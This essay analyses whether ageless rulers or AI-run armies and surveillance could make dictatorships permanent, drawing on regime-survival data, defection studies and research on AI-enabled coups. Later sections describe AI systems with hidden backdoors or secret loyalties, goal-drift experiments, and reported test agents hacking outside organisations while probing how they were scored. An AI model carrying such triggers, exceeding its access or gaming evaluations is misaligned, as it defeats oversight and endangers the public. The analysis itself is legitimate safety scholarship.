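Sandberg does not seem to have published the model, so other researchers cannot check which leaders he included, how he separated ageing from time in office, or how he treated leaders still in power. His average of twelve years is well above the seven that Geddes and colleagues found, so he probably used a different sample or definition.

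A more basic objection is that an average is a poor guide to the rare ruler whose hold on power is very secure. A commenter on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024) pointed out that dictators and democratic leaders differ more in how much their time in power varies than in its average length. Other critics worry that perhaps 2% of dictators could rule for more than 1,000 years if they did not age, and that this could not be detected in existing data.

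An average gain of four years is compatible with a few nearly permanent rulers, though it gives us no reason to think they would exist. Suppose that two of every 100 dictators are so secure that only old age removes them, after 30 years in power. If they stopped ageing and ruled for 1,000 years, the average for all 100 would rise by about 19 years. But very few modern rulers have lasted more than 50 years, so a model based on them includes almost no data on what happens later. If it stopped counting at 50 years, it would count only 20 extra years for each of the two secure dictators, which would raise the overall average by less than five months.

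The way long-serving dictators leave office gives the objection some support. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death was the most common exit, at 31%, followed by protests at 24% and coups at 10%. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands, death accounted for 40% of exits. So Sandberg was right that most dictators fall before they die, but this is less true of the ones who worry people most. Even so, if death accounts for half of a group's exits, removing it only doubles the group's remaining time in power, as long as the other risks stay constant.

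Better medicine may already be having a small effect of this kind. In the conference abstract *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. His results favour two explanations, that dictators live longer and that they have become better at keeping power, over a third, that they are older when they take over. Medicine therefore cannot account for the whole ten-year rise, and the rise is in the age of rulers, not in how long their regimes last.

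### When a dictator dies

Regimes usually survive a dictator's natural death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 in *When Dictators Die* (2016), and summarised their results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, the figures were 43% and 32%.

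Their explanation is that the people around a dying dictator have already chosen to support him, and they risk their privileges if they fight over the succession. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, for instance, power passed smoothly to his prime minister, although the constitution named someone else. About 22% of regimes without a strong party or military collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of the others.

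Comparing death with other ways rulers leave power makes death look safer for regimes than it is, because coups and revolts are often how regimes end. To judge what would happen if rulers stopped dying, we need to compare regimes whose rulers died with similar regimes whose rulers lived.

The loss of 24% of regimes over five years amounts to a little over 5% a year, compared with roughly 7% a year implied by the 14-year average lifespan of modern autocratic regimes. But rulers who died in office had held power for 16 years on average, so their regimes were probably already sturdier than most. Death may therefore have raised the risk somewhat, but these figures make a large effect unlikely.

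The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, made a better comparison, between successful assassinations and attempts in which the attacker fired a gun or set off a bomb but the leader survived. Whether the leader dies at that point is largely a matter of luck, so the failed attempts give a good idea of what would have happened if the assassinated leaders had lived. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports 298 serious attempts since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and the effect was still visible a decade later.

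This suggests that a ruler's death can matter more than the record of natural deaths implies. One possible reason is that assassinations are sudden, whereas the colleagues of a sick old ruler have time to agree on a successor. Failed attempts may also explain part of the gap, because a dictator who survives one can use it as an excuse for a crackdown. A move towards democracy also does not necessarily mean that the regime has ended.

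Individual rulers also affect how a country fares. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying deaths in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, whose timing usually has nothing to do with the economy. Their data on 1,108 leaders included 65 natural deaths and 12 fatal accidents (Kellogg Insight, *Do Leaders Matter?*). They found that leaders did affect growth, most strongly in autocracies. Keeping an autocrat alive could therefore change millions of lives even if his regime would have survived without him.

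Assassination also limits how long medicine could keep a ruler alive. According to the NBER summary, a leader's chance of being assassinated is just under 0.3% a year. A ruler who never aged and faced no danger except a constant 0.3% annual risk of assassination would have about a 5% chance of surviving 1,000 years. A digital ruler with well-protected backups might avoid this risk, but a biological one would still need bodyguards he could trust.

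### Heirs who can afford to wait

Monarchies found ways to outlast their rulers long before anyone imagined uploading a mind. They had good reason to, because monarchs' deaths in Europe between 1000 and 1800 often led to civil or international war (OUPblog, *The perennial problem of succession*, 2022). Kokkonen and Sundell's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who called the right of succession an "artificial eternity" and thought that without it people would return to war whenever their ruler died.

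Succession gives an autocrat two problems. If he has no heir, his supporters cannot be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies, so they may desert him as he gets old. If he names an heir, the heir has a reason to remove him. Primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait.

In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell tested this idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were much safer under primogeniture than where elites elected them or where the throne passed to the ruler's brother.

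| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Mean reign | Mean age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, which would make its benefits look larger than they were. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared periods within the same country, and found that the risk of deposition was still about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. They found a similar pattern in the survival of states, though the numbers are small. Ten of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout the period survived to its end, and foreign enemies conquered only one of the other nine. All 11 states that never used primogeniture lost their independence.

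Primogeniture would not protect an ageless ruler in this way, because even a young heir would gain nothing by waiting. Rebels might also become less patient. Magni Berton and Panel (2014) argue in *Elderhood and compliance* that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die, so the risk of civil war should fall as he ages.

On the other hand, an ageless ruler could promise to reward his supporters indefinitely, and they would not have to worry about succession. We do not know which effect would be stronger. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs were safer with no clear successor than with one close to their own age, so an ageless ruler might do best to have no heir. An AI successor could make the succession clear without threatening the ruler, since it need not have the goal of taking power early. But this depends on its builders getting its goals right, and on the ruler trusting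 that they had.

### Spain, China and North Korea

In 1969 Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor so that his regime would outlive him. The prince became king when Franco died in November 1975. But the new king appointed a reformist prime minister, Franco's parliament approved a law to allow free elections, and Spain held them in June 1977. The regime ended less than two years after Franco's death because his chosen successor did not want to preserve it, which is the risk an AI successor is supposed to remove.

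In China, the regime survived but changed course. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month the new leadership had arrested his closest radical allies, the Gang of Four. Deng Xiaoping had become the dominant leader by the end of 1978. In an exchange with readers on Econlib, Caplan calls China "amazingly lucky" to get a pragmatist instead of a second Maoist fanatic.

Luck is only part of Caplan's explanation. He also thinks revolutions bring ruthless true believers to power, while stable regimes attract more cautious opportunists, so later dictators tend to be milder than the founders. If he is right, stopping a founder from ageing would keep the most dangerous kind of ruler in power.

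North Korea has had two successions without either kind of change. Kim Jong Il took over from his father, Kim Il Sung, in 1994, and his son, Kim Jong Un, took over in 2011. Caplan expects that hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully or go along with change, because they did not have to win a ruthless contest for power, but the Kims have done neither so far. One of his readers suggested that a family dynasty can choose and prepare an equally brutal heir. That fits North Korea better, though one family is weak evidence.

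China's experience is closer to the usual pattern than Spain's. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied dictators who left office, by death or otherwise, after 20 years or more. They found that a year later the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31%, and a democracy in 24%. But repression tended to ease over the following five years, especially where one man had held most of the power. So ordinary people could lose a good deal if rulers stopped dying, even in countries where the regime would have survived anyway.

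### How much of the record depends on mortality

Regimes would probably fall almost as often if rulers did not die. Of the 79 regimes whose rulers died of natural causes, about 19 ended within five years of the death. Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes over nearly the same period, of which perhaps 225 ended. Even if the ruler's death caused all 19 endings, they make up only about 8% of all endings. Preventing those 19 would lengthen the average regime's life from 14 years to about 15.

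This leaves out regimes that fell while the ruler was still alive because people were preparing for his death. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to make his son Gamal president of Egypt turned part of the elite against him before the 2011 uprising. The true share of endings that depend on mortality could therefore be above 8%, but it would have to be several times higher to account for most regime endings.

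The answer is very different if we count the end of totalitarian rule rather than the end of the regime. Totalitarian rule ended in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China, and in the Soviet Union and China it ended when the ruler died. The claim that totalitarianism has never lasted therefore relies heavily on rulers being mortal, and those two endings are not evidence about a ruler who does not age.

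Rulers' deaths also matter more over 1,000 years than over 14. If each ruler lasted 20 years, a regime would have to survive 50 deaths. With a 6% chance of collapse each time, as in dictatorships with a strong party or military, it would have less than a 5% chance of surviving them all, even with no other dangers. To have an even chance, it would need to reduce the risk to about 1.4% per death. Some of the regimes behind the 6% figure would have collapsed anyway, so the added risk from a death is somewhat lower. The papacy has survived well over a hundred successions, so an ageless ruler is not strictly necessary, but few other institutions have managed anything similar.

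Ending ageing would remove the one limit on personal power that no dictator has escaped. But a ruler with a 3% annual risk of losing power for other reasons would still last only about 33 more years on average. To have an even chance of ruling for 1,000 years, he would have to remove nearly 98% of that risk, most of which comes from other people.

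## Judging what changes if enforcement does not depend on people

Insiders are the main threat to a dictator, since coups removed about two-thirds of those who left office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. But a ruler can't do without insiders, because nobody can guard prisons, break up protests and run ministries alone. If AI could do all this work, a ruler might no longer need anyone who could refuse an order.

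### How refusal spreads

An order to clear protesters from a square passes from the ruler to a minister, then to generals, unit commanders and soldiers. Anyone along the way can refuse or stall. But refusing alone is dangerous. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him, and his troops went in under other officers.

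Refusing is safer when others refuse too, so each enforcer has to guess what the rest will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how sensitive the outcome can be to one person. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to an army. Suppose the first of ten officers will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if one other officer has, the third if two others have, and so on. All ten end up refusing. Now suppose the first officer also waits for somebody else to refuse. Nobody goes first, so all ten obey, even though the other nine haven't changed.

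Protesters also have to guess whether soldiers will shoot. More of them will come out if they expect soldiers to hold their fire, and a larger crowd makes an order to shoot bloodier to carry out and easier to refuse. Outsiders rarely predict any of this. cmarmitage's *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change* summarises the economist Timur Kuran's explanation that people who fear the state hide their opinions, so a government looks more popular than it is until enough of them speak up.

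### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand reform. The authorities had about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, and a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's promise to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. But some of the militiamen stayed home. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting party chief, asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the march go ahead.

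The security forces did not mutiny, and we do not know whether they would have fired if Hackenberg had ordered them to. He held back partly because he doubted them and partly because the crowd was so large. East Germany's leaders also knew that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Once the march had ended peacefully, people had much less reason to be afraid. Well over 100,000 marched the following Monday. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power two days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

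In Moscow, refusal was more open. On 18 August 1991, a group of Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea to stop his reforms, and the next day they sent tanks into the capital. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they controlled nearly all the country's armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building, with tens of thousands of people around it. Some tank crews joined him. By most later accounts, the plan to storm the building failed because officers of Alpha, the KGB's special unit, refused to take part. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

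Obedient machines would have made more difference in Moscow than in Leipzig. The Moscow plotters had decided to use force but couldn't find enough people to do it. In Leipzig, a machine army would have removed one of Hackenberg's doubts, but he would still have had to decide whether to kill his neighbours without clear instructions from Berlin.

### How often security forces defect

In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a regime, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32% of the successful violent ones. Where the government cracked down violently, defections more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

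As a rough estimate from these figures, if every success that involved defections by security forces had failed, and nothing else had changed, the success rate would have dropped from 53% to about 25% for nonviolent campaigns and from 26% to about 18% for violent ones. So obedient security forces would have defeated many of these movements, but not all. Stephan and Chenoweth note that many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe succeeded without such defections, perhaps because civilian officials changed sides instead.

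The calculation is only a rough guide. Some of the campaigns would have won without defections, because soldiers often change sides once they see who is winning. But the strict definition misses cases like Leipzig, where the fear of refusal may have been enough. The data also leave out movements that the authorities crushed before anyone noticed them, and in those the enforcers presumably obeyed.

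The book that followed, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), is the source of some much larger figures. Levine's summary of the book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections. cmarmitage repeats a claim that defections made success 46 times more likely, which is about ten times the effect in the 2008 article. The two estimates are unlikely to both be right. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) argues that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a paper from August in which they call the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent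 ones, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the figure of 46.

### Replacing the people

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove this check on rulers, because loyal AGI systems could do every task a regime needs to survive, including commanding the army, gathering intelligence and producing energy and goods. Strikes, desertion and go-slows would then no longer harm the regime, so opponents would have to attack it actively while AI systems watched them.

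Automating the army and the economy would also end rulers' much older dependence on the public, and with it the bargaining power that this dependence gave the public. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. One reason is that rulers needed mass armies, which were easier to raise if they offered political rights in return. This may be why European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers also needed taxes to pay for the wars, and later they needed educated workers.

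Private weapons would probably be a poor substitute for this bargaining power. Von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed population. Libyans had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO air power to help overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

The same technology could also help someone take power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army then buys. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion and hacking to take power. The plotters in Moscow had none of these options,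 so they needed Alpha.

But *AGI and Lock-in* makes two strong assumptions in its argument about keeping power. The regime must already have uncontested military and economic dominance, and it must be able to make any number of AI systems that stay loyal. A middling dictatorship that buys its AI from abroad would meet neither condition, and its foreign supplier might be able to switch off its AI police.

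### What watching everyone would cost

Finnveden and colleagues also consider an extreme form of surveillance, in which a separate AGI watches each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips at the time. Together these could probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, each watcher would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's annual output. There were also only enough chips for a few million watchers.

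Those prices are now out of date. Finnveden and colleagues say that the price of computation has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued after 2022, the $10 would be between $1 and $5 in 2026, and watching everyone would cost between about $70 trillion and $340 trillion a year, compared with world output of roughly $120 trillion. On the same trends, the cost would fall to 1% of the world's 2022 output between about 2034 and 2059. These figures are extrapolations rather than actual prices, and AGI itself might bring chip prices down much faster.

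A regime could manage with far less. At East Germany's ratio of one spy to 66 citizens, watching the whole world would take about 120 million AI systems and cost roughly $1 trillion to $5 trillion a year at the projected 2026 prices, which is similar to what the world spends on its armed forces. A dominant regime might need fewer, since *AGI and Lock-in* suggests it would mainly have to stop people from acquiring powerful weapons, from leaving its territory to build a rival, and perhaps from spreading certain ideas.

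The cost of computation is unlikely to protect anyone from surveillance for long. It is harder to build AI that can monitor people reliably, and then to find someone or something to act on what it detects.

### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on AI and unrest in an existing autocracy. It combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI. After unrest, police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The technology's effect is therefore hard to measure, because the places with the most AI are often those that had the most unrest.

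Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can change whether people protest on a given day, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and the weather does not depend on how much AI the police have. They compared how strongly similar weather affected unrest in places with more and less police AI.

Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. Its effect was about half as large where the police had bought cameras as well. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made a clear difference. This suggests that police AI itself suppressed unrest, and that places with more of it were not just better run. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the data are compatible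 with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about a half.

The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest evidence in the data of machines replacing enforcers, but policing was still far from automated, since officers had to study the AI's results and other officers had to make the arrests.

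Facial recognition seems to work mostly by identifying people or frightening them off before a crowd forms. A regime that prevents crowds never has to find out whether its soldiers would fire on them, but if a crowd does form, the regime depends on its soldiers as much as East Germany's did. Beraja and colleagues themselves say that China's political stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

They also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, much of it for ordinary commercial customers, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. So one government's purchases may improve such tools and make them easier for other governments to buy.

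### Machines that refuse, or fail to obey

One reply is that developers could build AI systems that refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic asks this of its Claude models in the constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution says that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Its reason is that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove this need.

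If it worked, this could be a better check than human soldiers, who often obey out of fear for themselves or their families. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a government can use other models or change the rules. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A democratic government asking for lawful uses is very different from a dictator demanding a massacre, but the dispute shows that a developer can lose a great deal by refusing and that governments can turn to a more willing supplier.

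AI refusal is therefore likely to matter most before a dictatorship exists, when someone trying to seize power has to use systems that other people built. A ruler who already controls the developers can order a version that obeys. Refusal is therefore a reason to think permanent rule is less likely to arise, but a much weaker reason to think it would end.

AI systems may also disobey without anyone wanting them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that several hundred agents that should have had no contact with each other had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. These agents were a long way from an army, and the companies may well fix these faults.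 But anyone thinking of replacing human soldiers with such systems would have good reason to worry that they might disobey in other ways.

This sort of disobedience would do little for the public. The officers in Moscow refused partly because they did not want to kill the people in front of them. METR thought that the agents in the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. An AI army with goals of its own might well overthrow a dictator and then treat everyone else no better than the dictator did.

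Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* disagreed about how likely this is. One argued that a human takeover would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. But the same commenter pointed out that if AI systems took over a country and then handed it to the person who had asked them to, this would be some evidence that they obey people. A ruler who survived the first few years might therefore have reason to trust the systems, although their goals could still drift later.

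### One force and one set of controls

Someone else can take control of even a perfectly obedient force. To take over a human army, a plotter has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them might report him. An AI army could run on one system, and whoever took control of that system might control the whole force at once. The plotter could be a foreign hacker, the security chief or an engineer with the right password. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about threats to a dominant regime, because a hack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might do worldwide damage in a centralised one.

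Suppose an order needs 20 human units, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The probability that all 20 obey is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If 20 copies of one AI system replace them, also with a 5% chance of refusing, and the copies always make the same choice, there is a 95% chance that they all obey and a 5% chance that they all refuse. The chance of any refusal falls from about 64% to 5%, but if the copies do refuse, the ruler has nobody else to send, whereas China's leaders still had other people to send after Xu Qinxian refused.

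Testing would help, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system could pass every test and behave badly only in response to an input that the testers cannot produce. Their example uses a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Whoever made the number knows the primes, but nobody else can find them in a reasonable time. An engineer could therefore hide a rule in an AI soldier that made it obey anyone who supplied the primes. The testers could try to find the rule by examining the system's internal workings, or put the system under supervision whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for it could eventually make its AI highly transparent, but even then the regime could not be sure that nobody had hidden anything.

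The ruler could also divide control. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can take over. The ruler could do the same, much as past dictators kept rival armies and secret police forces to watch each other. But then a plotter might persuade one supplier to change sides, and the rival systems might fight. He could instead require several people to approve each major order. This would protect him from a single traitor, but those people could refuse together, so he would again depend on the loyalty of a small group.

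### Which parts of the check would remain

How much of the old check survives depends on how much work the machines do.

| Possible obstacle to the ruler | AI watches, people enforce | AI enforces, people run the economy | AI does every essential task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or police refuse | Remains, but fewer crowds form | Gone | Gone |
| Workers and officials strike | Remains | Remains | Gone |
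| Insiders stage a coup | Remains | Remains, but takes fewer people | Only those who can control the AI |
| Whoever gives the orders holds back | Remains | Remains | Remains if a person gives them |
| Someone seizes the AI force | Not possible | Possible | Possible |

Today's digital autocracies are in the first column. The second column may be the most dangerous for a ruler, because he would have given up his human army but would still depend on human engineers and workers.

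In the invented example of 100 regime endings, coups contributed 2.4 percentage points to the 5% annual risk of ending, and uprisings contributed 0.8. If AI enforcement removed both, the annual risk would fall to 1.8%, and the mean lifespan would rise from 20 years to about 56. If there were also a 0.5% chance each year that someone seized control of the AI, the risk would be 2.3% and the mean lifespan about 43 years. AI enforcement would still more than double the regime's expected life, but the risk would be more than 30 times the 0.07% a year that gives an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. Nobody knows whether a regime could keep the risk of losing control of its software that low for 1,000 years, since no state has ever had an army that depended on software.

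A sceptic can count each successful seizure as the end of a regime, provided that a different group takes over under different rules. For everyone outside that group, such an ending could be much worse than those in Leipzig and Moscow, where the next government would have needed the people who refused. An AI army would not need the public's cooperation any more under whoever seized it than under the previous ruler.

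## Judging what changes if new generations do not bring new values

An obedient army protects a regime only while the people in charge are willing to use it. By the late 1980s the Soviet leaders were no longer willing to kill on the scale that had once kept their party in power. Generational turnover may have caused this. AI might prevent such a change by putting a regime's aims into machines whose goals stay fixed, or by shaping what new generations want.

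### From Stalin's circle to Gorbachev

Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest deputy, signed lists that sent thousands of people to their deaths. He was still defending the purges when he died in 1986, at 96, even though Stalin had ordered the arrest of Molotov's wife. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, was born 41 years after Molotov. The police had arrested both of Gorbachev's grandfathers in the 1930s. He began his party career just before Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and on trips to Western Europe in the 1970s he saw that people there lived much better.

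In an Econlib (2010) post, Caplan argues that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev were not evil enough to keep power. He says Stalin would have stayed in office by murdering a few million people, starting with active dissidents. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan adds that Gorbachev was a cautious opportunist who did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved the regime. In an Econlib (2005) post, he had already blamed such losses of faith on contact with freer countries.

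The ages of the people involved fit this account only partly. Soviet repression fell most steeply just after Stalin's death in 1953, when his own associates announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Deng Xiaoping, who dismantled Maoism, was only 11 years younger than Mao and had joined the party in the 1920s. Both changes followed a ruler's death, but neither needed a new generation. Three of the leading plotters who tried to stop Gorbachev's reforms in August 1991 were six years younger than he was.

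New ideas may not have decided who won power, either. The historian Joseph Torigian accepts that the successors of Stalin and Mao were more open to reform, but *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian, 2023) attributes the victories of Khrushchev and Deng to intrigue. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Torigian says that Chinese leadership struggles up to the 1980s were about managing a suspicious top leader who kept changing his mind, not about competing policies. If he is right, the next leader's values were partly a matter of luck.

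Other explanations of the Soviet collapse give the leaders a smaller role. Carleton College's *Central Aspects of Post-Totalitarianism* distinguishes change by choice, by decay and by "societal conquest", and Caplan's account mainly covers the first two. Economic decline contributed. By Western estimates, Soviet growth had slowed from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 2% by the early 1980s, and in 1986 the price of oil, a major export, fell by about half. But North Korea's regime survived a much worse slump in the 1990s, including a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

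Nationalism broke up the Soviet state. More than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence in December 1991. But Ukrainians and Lithuanians had fought Soviet rule in the 1940s, and Stalin's forces had crushed them. By 1990 Moscow was much less willing to crush such resistance. Caplan's account therefore explains the regime's failure to defend itself better than it explains the threat it faced. A leadership that still had Stalin's aims might well have survived 1991, though with the same failing economy.

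### Do people change their minds?

The public's values can change along with its leaders' values. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested something similar in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They used the General Social Survey, which asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years. If people change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if their views are settled and their answers only vary temporarily, both earlier answers should predict the third about equally well. Answers to most questions fitted the settled pattern better, though Kiley and Vaisey found more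 lasting change on a few prominent issues such as gay rights.

Large changes in public opinion therefore often, but not always, depend on younger people replacing older ones. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Roughly two in five adults in 2021 were under 18 or not yet born in 1996. Even if all of them had supported same-sex marriage, and no older people had changed their minds, support would have reached only about 60%.

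If most people keep the views they formed when young, a population that stopped ageing might change its values very slowly, even without censorship. But a drift too small for a survey to detect over four years could add up to a complete reversal over four hundred. The survey answers also come from people in a democracy, while people who fear their government may hide a change of mind for decades.

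### Storing a goal

A regime could try to avoid the problem by having AI systems hold its aims. The simplest form of digital error correction stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, three times. If one copy flips by accident, the computer restores it from the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the chance that at least two flip is about three in a trillion. Better codes give the same protection with less storage.

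Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that this stays practical for very long calculations, because the hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A fire or an earthquake could still destroy all the copies in one building, so the regime would also keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost. With these precautions, a file describing the regime's goals could probably last for millions of years.

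Even a perfectly preserved goal can be hard to apply. Suppose a founder orders an AI system to keep his country's citizens in power, and people later learn to copy their minds into computers. The founder's words do not settle whether each copy is a citizen. The system would have to interpret them, and its interpretation could change as it learned more.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI system's goals might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, so that learning new facts could occasionally shift them. Error correction would not detect such a shift, because no bit would have flipped by mistake. The shift would be much less of a worry if engineers could build a system whose goals were completely separate from the rest of its thinking.

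The main remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to consult the original AI system. Before an important decision, the regime would start several unaltered copies of it and give them only the information they needed. It could present the evidence to each copy in a different order and have them compare their conclusions. It could also periodically reset the systems doing routine work, and have less experienced copies question the ones that had learned the most.

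If the copies still disagreed, a cautious regime could choose a safe option and keep its systems away from the subject. It could even ban philosophy or stop technological progress to avoid situations its founders had not considered. This would be dangerous for a country with rivals, but less so for a world government. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

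### When the copies vote

Several copies can also vote, which works very well if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each copy has a chance *p* of 1% of misjudging whether a decision fits the founder's goals. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two are, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.03%. The last column of the table adds a 0.1% chance that something makes every copy err in the same way.

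| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with shared errors too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding copies almost eliminates independent errors but does not reduce shared ones. If five copies voted on one crucial decision a year and made only independent errors, the regime would have about a 99% chance of going 1,000 years without a wrong decision. The shared errors would lower that chance to 36%, and even a million copies would not raise it above 37%.

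If every wrong decision ended the regime, which not all would, the shared errors alone would produce an annual risk of 0.1%. That is far below the 0.7 percentage points that generational turnover contributed in the invented example of 100 regime endings, but above the 0.07% annual risk that gives a regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Identical copies with the same information are likely to share many errors. The regime could use systems with different designs and training, but then their goals might differ slightly from the start. Voting can also make the regime more likely to abandon the founder's goals. If new evidence gives each of nine copies an independent 60% chance of abandoning them, the chance that a majority does so is 73%. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority votes only against drift that is effectively random.

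### Testing whether AI systems keep their goals

Researchers have started to measure goal drift, the tendency of an AI system to stray from a goal it has been given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then came under pressure from news articles and emails to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but were never told to switch. The researchers compared the share of the budget each model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal with its share in a run without this pressure. They scored drift from 0, for no drop in that share, to 1, the maximum.

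When the instructions just stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to make profits. Telling a model that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

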